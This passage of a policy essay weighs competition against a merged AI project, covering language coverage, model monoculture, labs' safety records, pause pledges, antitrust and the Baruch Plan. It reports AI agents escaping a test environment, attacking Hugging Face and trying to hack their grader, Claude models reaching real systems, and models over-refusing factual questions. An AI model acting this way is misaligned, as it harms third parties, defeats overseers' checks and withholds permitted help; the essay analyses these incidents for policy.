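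For a large developer, the main obstacle to serving small languages is therefore a shortage of text, not compute. The ATLAS rule assumes that each added language brings 83 per cent as much text as the existing ones had, and most of the world's languages have far less than that in writing. A local archive, broadcaster or school system might be able to supply the missing text, but a company has little commercial reason to collect it. This supports Ho and colleagues' argument for an international body that would serve neglected communities.

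Models can also cost more to use in small languages. They split text into tokens using a vocabulary built mostly from common languages, so the same passage can take many more tokens in an uncommon one. Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found differences of up to 15 times. At Fable 5.2's price, an input that costs $8 in one language would then cost $120 in another, though newer vocabularies have probably narrowed the gap. A model dedicated to a small language avoids the problem by using its own vocabulary.

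In professional fields that rely on text, large general models have often overtaken dedicated ones. Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model in 2023, partly on its own financial archive. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al.) found that GPT-4, with no special training, was much better than Bloomberg's model at answering questions about company accounts. Dedicated models kept an advantage on a few narrow tasks, such as picking out the names of people and organisations. A specialist model makes more sense when the general model was not trained on the relevant kind of data.

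### The CERN and Mistral physics model

Particle physics has data of that kind. On October 15, 2026, CERN and the French AI company Mistral signed a statement of intent to build a "Large Physics Model". They plan to train it on billions of simulated proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator.

Physicists currently use a chain of separate algorithms to turn the detector's signals into a list of particles. The new model would learn the whole chain. It would also identify particles, flag unexpected signals and help to evaluate designs for future detectors. Simulation is useful for training because physicists know exactly which particles they put into each simulated collision, so they can check the model's every answer. But the model could wrongly learn features of the simulation that real collisions lack.

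CERN has about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of collision data, and an upgrade due around 2030 will increase the number of collisions tenfold. No AI company could buy a comparable collection. CERN and Mistral have not announced a budget or timetable for their planned model, according to *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026).

Many people who call for a "CERN for AI" have a general frontier model in mind. CERN itself, in partnership with a private company, has chosen a specialised model for a task where it has the best data in the world. Building specialised models seems a promising role for joint projects, because it does not require them to outspend the leading developers. Similar projects could use weather records or medical scans if the owners agreed to share them.

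Using one model for the whole chain would also introduce a new risk of shared errors. When CERN announced the Higgs boson in 2012, two experiments, ATLAS and CMS, had each found it with separate detectors and analyses. If both had relied on the same model to interpret their signals, a mistake in the model could have appeared in both results, so their agreement would have been less convincing.

### When everyone relies on the same model

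Researchers call it a monoculture when many users rely on the same model or on very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole field planted with one variety.

Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If all three use the same model, the total number of errors is unchanged, but every employer rejects the same 10 per cent.

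Errors that only partly overlap cause much of the same harm. If a shared blind spot accounts for half of each employer's errors, every employer rejects the same 5 per cent of suitable applicants, which is 50 times as many as they would all reject if their errors were independent.

Monoculture can harm employers too, as Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same candidates, choosing in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own assessor or with an algorithm available to both. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is an algorithm that is more accurate than the assessors and that both firms would choose, even though their combined hires would be better without it.

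Two firms can make worse hires overall when both use the same algorithm than when each uses its own, less accurate assessor. Suppose each firm hires one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that an assessor puts in the wrong order halves the probability of that ranking, so the assessor ranks the best candidate first 57.1 per cent of the time. For the algorithm, each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.46, and the best candidate comes first 59.8 per cent of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other one uses. But if both use it, the two people they hire are worth 2.472 in total on average, compared with 2.483 if both use their own assessors.

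The algorithm does worse overall because, once the first firm has taken the top-ranked candidate, the second has to take the next one from the same ranking. A separate assessor might notice that the algorithm had underrated someone.

The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first about 60.5 per cent of the time. Employers can therefore still benefit from a sufficiently accurate shared model. Applicants it wrongly rejects have more reason to object than employers do, because greater accuracy reduces their number but those still rejected have nowhere else to apply.

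Monoculture also has some advantages for applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) found that monoculture matches more people to their first choice, because someone the shared algorithm rates highly gets offers everywhere and can pick. It also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications, since being assessed again by the same algorithm doesn't improve their chances.

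### Whether rival models differ

Rival companies' models often make the same mistakes, so competition protects less against monoculture than it would if their mistakes differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

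Models from the same developer, or with the same design, had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different developers and designs. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. They also found that a model grading other models' work gives higher scores to models that resemble it. This weakens the case for using one company's model to check another's.

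Part of the similarity may come from the tests. As models improve, they get the easy questions right, and the questions they still miss include badly written ones and misleading ones that would also fool many people. But models also resemble one another on questions with no right answer, which the tests would not explain. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver.

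Rival developers are likely to build similar models because they train on much of the same public text, hire from the same group of researchers and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Some also train on the output of one another's models. Companies gain from scoring higher than their rivals on these benchmarks, but they gain little from making different errors.

These studies leave open whether a monopoly would be worse. Models that agree on 60 per cent of their shared errors still give different answers on the other 40 per cent, and a single model used by everyone would remove those differences. Rival companies' models also differ in ways the tests did not measure, such as what they refuse to discuss. If one company's safeguards block someone for no good reason, that person can often get an answer from another company's model.

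### One base model, many adaptations

As a compromise, a shared project could train one large base model and let many organisations adapt it. A national broadcaster could train it further on its archive, a hospital on its records and a ministry on its laws. Belfield's licensed operators would work roughly this way.

The main advantage of a shared model is that nobody has to repeat the most expensive stage of training. Longpre and colleagues found that, for models with 2 billion parameters, adapting a multilingual base gives better results than training from scratch until the developer has trained on between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few small languages have that much text, so adaptation is the better method for them. Operators with their own copy of the weights would also be harder to cut off than customers of a hosted service, though every copy is another target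 for thieves.

Adaptation would do less to correct errors that come from a shared base model. Further training changes how the model behaves on the new material but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place. If the base model's training text describes a region badly, every adaptation will start with the same gaps, and a developer in another country may not know to look for them. The base model also fixes the vocabulary, so text in a language that it splits into too many tokens stays expensive to process unless the operator rebuilds the vocabulary.

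Adaptation would also give the operators little control over future models. The project's owners would still decide when to release a new base, what it could do and who received it. After each release, the operators would have to repeat their work or stay with an old model. SEA-LION's developers have the same problem now, but they can choose among bases from Google, Alibaba and others.

The project could reduce the danger of shared errors by training two bases with separate teams and different data. Suppose the three employers each pick one of the two bases at random, and each base wrongly rejects 10 per cent of suitable applicants, independently of the other. There is a one in four chance that all three employers pick the same base. The share of suitable applicants rejected everywhere is then

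0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 1% = 3.25%,

compared with 10 per cent for a single base. Two bases cost about twice as much to train, and the calculation assumes that their errors are independent, which those of today's competing models are not. The project's managers would have to instruct the second team to do things differently.

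## The safety record of competing developers

Unlike a hypothetical merged project, today's competing developers have a safety record that can be examined. It includes an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. The damage was small. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, so a company under intense competition can stop some of its work, at least after an incident like this.

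Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth case, from January, in a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

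It is hard to tell how much rivalry contributed to these incidents. Any laboratory can misconfigure a test, though rushing makes such mistakes more likely and leaves less time to find them. The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months. The evidence about OpenAI is more suggestive. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that, months before the first attacks, staff had warned the company's leaders about safety and the leaders had dismissed the warnings.

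### Grades for nine companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. "Existential safety" covers how prepared a company is to keep control of AI much more capable than today's.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
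|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F | No |

Eight of the companies also appeared in the winter edition. Four of them have since dropped a grade or more, and only Meta has risen.

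The three companies that lead in capability also have the three best safety grades, so a developer can evidently lead without neglecting safety more than its rivals do. Grades range from C+ to F even though all nine companies face strong competition, which suggests that management also matters a good deal. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, was interviewed by Krishan (2026) for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* and would not speculate about whether the leaders do better because they are American or because they are the richest and have been working on AI the longest.

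The institute sent each company a survey, and the four that did not answer ranked last. Their average score was 0.58, compared with 1.83 for those that answered. These four may be less careful, or the experts may have had less evidence in their favour. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts are known for serious concerns about advanced AI, and quotes Mistral's objection that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safeguards. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades, though perhaps in much the same order.

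The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish about their policies, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. The experts considered evidence only up to June 3, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

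### What outside reviewers could see

A reviewer with access to a company's private documents can check claims that a grading panel has to take on trust. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is not very reassuring, because every developer is competing to make its models more capable.

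After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. But the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and did not inspect its systems.

METR had much wider access for its next assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and can change it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous edition.

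This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason may well be sound, since publishing the material could have sped up the race. But rivalry then directly limits what the public can learn about safety, and the limit gets tighter as reviewers see more. A merged national project would have no domestic competitors to hide its methods from, but it would still have foreign ones, and governments tend to classify more than companies redact.

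### Testing time and promises to pause

The best-known evidence of hurried testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months in the past. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months. Better automated tests could explain part of the reduction, but some testers thought the work had become less thorough and blamed competitive pressure.

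The US government's voluntary 30-day review of new models should in principle stop companies from competing to shorten that part of the process. But it reportedly covers only the models best at hacking (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026), and because it is secret, outsiders can't check whether any company has skipped it.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence collection, told Krishan that Anthropic used to promise such a pause, but that under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy "they're only going to consider such pauses if their competitors do ...". She said that OpenAI had attached similar conditions and that Google DeepMind and Meta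 had withdrawn their pledges entirely.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the adjustment publicly and determine, by its own judgement, that the risks had really changed and that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

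These clauses are the clearest evidence that rivalry weakens precautions, because the companies themselves give competitors as the reason. Companies can also use competitors as an excuse for dropping a promise that has become burdensome. But they are right that most of the danger remains if one laboratory stops and the rest carry on, as Gan's model also implies.

A promise to pause if others do could be the start of a common rule, but nobody has been given the job of deciding when the condition is met. Reviewers for the index complained that the companies' calls for a joint pause named no trigger and no adjudicator, and that nobody was willing to go first. A government could supply the trigger and the adjudicator without merging any laboratories.

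### From the pacing campaign to the White House Accord

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow AI development. Over the following weeks, some of the companies' researchers spoke more bluntly. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he thought the company was trying its best.

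On September 12, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He said that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two.

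Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its competitors did, but it did not commit to slowing down alone. Amodei specified that limiting the pace would not mean halting training.

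Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that two other company leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, soon responded favourably to him. The US government was less receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said shortly before that the country could not pause because China would not, which is the same reasoning the companies apply to one another.

On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. No Chinese company signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

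| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of these and make sure the company acts on them |

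The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts it would not slow the race.

The audits could still make a difference, especially at xAI, which got an F for governance in the *AI Safety Index*. Much depends on the external auditor, because the other three layers are parts of the company. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors answer to the state, and a bank cannot redact what they tell the regulator.

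Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. By then Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. It had also released new versions of its best model in September and November, so the campaign had not visibly slowed its own products.

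### How rivals help one another

Amodei thinks competition can also produce a "race to the top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in those practices. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. This is plausible when researchers are scarce and care about safety, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence.

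The spread of safety frameworks fits his story fairly well. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. Governments deserve some of the credit, because 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such documents. Imitation can also weaken safety commitments. When the company with the best reputation makes its promise to pause conditional, its rivals can do the same without looking worse.

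Rivals have occasionally tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which avoided false answers but made the models less useful. A merged project would have to create an internal rival team to get the same scrutiny.

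Companies also share safety research that they could keep private. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta helped write a joint paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The paper warned that some training methods could make this reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing, and urged developers to preserve its reliability. Companies lose little by publishing this kind of work, since it reveals few of the methods that make a model more capable. Anthropic is much less willing to share safety evidence that does reveal those methods, as its redactions show.

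Cooperation is easier when both companies face the same immediate danger and the government is involved. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. They had informed the government, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research. Neither company would gain much by publishing such a weakness first, but either could gain a great deal by breaking an agreement to slow down.

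### What competition law allows

American antitrust law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of joint research or a technical standard, so developers can probably publish safety methods, test each other's models and warn one another about attacks. They may also lobby jointly for a law that would slow them all down. Agreeing privately to delay products or limit training is much riskier, because it resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts normally condemn without weighing its benefits. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

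If AI companies privately agreed to slow down for safety, their good motive might not be a sufficient antitrust defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that its engineers must not compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court refused to accept that competition was the danger and left it to Congress to make exceptions. The AI companies' argument would be fairly similar to the society's.

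Courts and regulators have reason to be suspicious of cooperation on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting they had done so. If AI companies agreed to introduce safeguards only when all of them were ready, the more careful companies might have to delay theirs until the others caught up.

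Informal encouragement from the White House would not necessarily protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. Congress could exempt pacing from antitrust law, or the president could try to use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out approved voluntary agreements for national defence. The government used this power during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to limit AI research would stretch it further, but the precedent suggests that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than the law.

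A merger would not avoid these problems. Regulators can challenge a merger that substantially reduces competition, and combining the three leading developers would certainly do that. A government that wanted a single project would have to pass legislation or deliberately choose not to object, and it could use the same political effort to establish a common rule.

### Whether restraint protects incumbents

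The companies calling for restraint have the most to gain from fewer competitors. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that no developer can stop spending and collect its profits. Each new model forces rival developers to build a better one. He thinks the companies would like to stop, but a pact not to compete would be illegal and would leave the market to cheap Chinese models. Fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to permit the pact and protect the companies from Chinese competition.

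The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that complicated rules become a barrier to entry, because a ten-person start-up, unlike Anthropic, cannot afford to comply with them. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. He does not want the industry to regulate itself.

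Amodei wants government support for coordination between companies, and he wants the United States to maintain its export controls on China. These requests fit Doctorow's account, but someone who sincerely believed in the danger would probably make them too, so we cannot infer his motive from them. People with less to gain have given similar warnings, including Coxon, who gave up his job. The lobbying record is also hard to reconcile with the theory that large companies want regulation to keep out small ones. According to Alex Bores, a New York legislator, OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in several states. That suggests OpenAI is insincere about safety, but a company that wanted barriers to entry should have welcomed the audits.

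The effect of a limit depends more on its design than on its supporters' motives. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53, for example, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they are unlikely to affect a ten-person start-up. A limit that let the leaders keep selling their existing models while preventing anyone else from catching up would favour the leaders. Governments could reduce that advantage by letting smaller developers train up to the leaders' level, or by taxing the extra profits. They could also set the limit themselves instead of leaving it to the companies' meetings under the accord.

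Doctorow's objection applies even more strongly to a merger that left the companies' shareholders in charge, since customers would have nowhere else to go. Public ownership would remove private profit, but the project's managers and its government would still have an interest in keeping competitors out.

### Comparison with a merged project

A fair test of whether centralisation improves safety would compare rival developers with a merged project working on similar models at the same time. No such project exists, and every company in the *AI Safety Index* has competitors. Comparing these companies with one another does not show what a merger would do, because the leaders' higher scores have several possible explanations. Being ahead may give them time to be careful, in which case a merger might help by creating a larger lead. They may also score best because they are rich, or because they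 want to impress researchers and customers who could go elsewhere, an incentive that a merger would weaken.

A project without rivals can also be reckless. In January 1986, NASA had no American competitor in launching astronauts, but it was under pressure to keep to its schedule. It launched the space shuttle *Challenger* the morning after a contractor's engineers advised against it, and all seven people on board died. The executives who reportedly dismissed warnings at OpenAI might have done the same in a government laboratory with a deadline.

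Comparing the same companies over time is no easier, because the technology has changed along with the competition. The models of 2023 could not have carried out the attacks of 2026, however carelessly their developers had tested them. Incidents are therefore likely to increase as models improve, even if competition stays the same. Some precautions have improved too. METR had far more access to Anthropic in autumn 2026 than outside evaluators had to any developer a few years earlier, although competition was at least as intense.

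The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them and how much it chooses to reveal. Anthropic found its fourth case only because it was preparing to show its records to METR. A company that never searched would have nothing to report and might appear safer. Similarly, a merged project that worked in secret could have more accidents than today's companies and still have a better public record.

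## Lessons from nuclear arms control

In 1946 the United States proposed a single worldwide project for atomic energy. An international authority would have owned the world's uranium and every plant that could make material for a bomb, and no country could lawfully have built its own. This is the closest historical precedent for a shared AI laboratory combined with a ban on rivals. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and by 1964 five countries had tested atomic bombs.

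### Ownership instead of inspection

The plan began with five consultants to the State Department. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group, and its physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs. They first looked for a way to inspect countries that had promised not to make bombs. After seven weeks, they concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection could not provide security by itself. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, because Dean Acheson chaired the committee that commissioned it.

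The main difficulty with inspection was that a plant making fuel for power stations does much the same work as one making material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as meters. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good people would take the dreary job. They also thought an agency that did no research could not recognise an unfamiliar kind of factory. A country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat.

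They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous activities. It would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Inspection would then be much simpler, because a uranium mine run by anyone else would be illegal whatever its purpose. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research. With a licence, they could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, treated by the Authority to make it unsuitable for bombs.

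Even this limited monopoly would have covered a lot of civilian industry. Making the fuel also generates power, so the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants. The boundary between safe and dangerous work was also less secure than they thought. They estimated that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from a licensed power station into a few weapons. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) states that denaturing the fuel as the consultants imagined is not technically possible. A treaty that exempts AI models below some limit could make a similar mistake, so it would need a way to revise the limit, as the consultants proposed for the Authority.

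The Authority would have had only token guards. It would have relied for protection on spreading its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over theirs and start on equal terms. MacAskill's plan to put half of his project's computing power outside the United States follows similar reasoning, but a country that seized a complete copy of the model's weights would have the finished product.

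### Who would disarm first

The United States would have given up its secrets in stages. It would reveal enough during the negotiations for other countries to judge the plan, most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, and industrial methods when the Authority was ready to run plants. It would reveal the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

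President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of June 14, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he kept most of the consultants' ideas but added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He argued that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order of the steps.

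| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of uranium and thorium | Ban on making and using atomic bombs |
| Existing bombs | United States gives them up once controls work | United States destroys them within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| Violations | Punishment without a veto | National penalties, with the veto kept for UN action |

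Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that other countries were not making them.

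Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, even by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. But the United States and its allies had a majority at the UN, so Soviet leaders saw the veto as their protection against an authority that the Americans might control.

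The Soviet position softened a little. In November, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov got Stalin's approval to propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make decisions by majority vote, though he would not give up the veto over punishment. On December 30, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals 10-0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in 1948, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next year, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

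### Explanations of the failure

The simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, and in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko's view forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Stalin approved inspections a few weeks later, which is consistent with wanting a bomb if, as Holloway thinks, he also wanted a reasonable-sounding alternative to the American plan.

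American support was weak too. Military leaders wanted the bomb to deter a larger Soviet army in Europe. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they had little reason to trade it for a treaty. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

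Some of the blame also falls on Baruch. Truman appointed him largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. His changes may have made the proposal harder to accept, but they don't explain the dispute over who should disarm first, since the Acheson-Lilienthal report already let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process.

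The hardest problem was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had some reason to worry. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot urged the United States to threaten atomic attacks on Soviet plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan faced so many obstacles that clearer policymaking alone would probably not have saved it. They suggest that the outcome might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945, or if the two sides had been equally strong and so could have found a symmetrical bargain more easily. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

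The conflict between inspection and security is the explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure that is most relevant to AI, because it does not depend on Stalin. In one respect, the United States and China are better placed to resolve this conflict than the United States and the Soviet Union were. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is a much smaller gap than that between a country with the bomb and one without it. But the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. A treaty that froze both countries' chips at current levels would preserve that advantage, and China might object to it for the same reason the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan.

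### Inspecting national programmes

Governments eventually adopted something close to the system that Lilienthal's group had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants that countries own and run. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, most countries accept inspections, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and get access to civilian technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament.

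Inspectors compare each plant's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between visits. The IAEA's basic unit is roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is ready for use in a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss of one unit within about a month. It has a few hundred inspectors for the whole world, whereas the consultants of 1946 expected one plant to need 300. The consultants were too pessimistic about inspection, although it helps that few countries have enrichment plants.

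The non-proliferation system has probably done much to limit the number of nuclear powers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and in 2026 there are nine. American promises to defend allies also helped, because they gave countries such as Germany and Japan less need for their own weapons. The IAEA helped South Africa show that it had disarmed, after it dismantled six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

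Inspectors missed a large secret programme in Iraq, however, because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up stronger rules that give it wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

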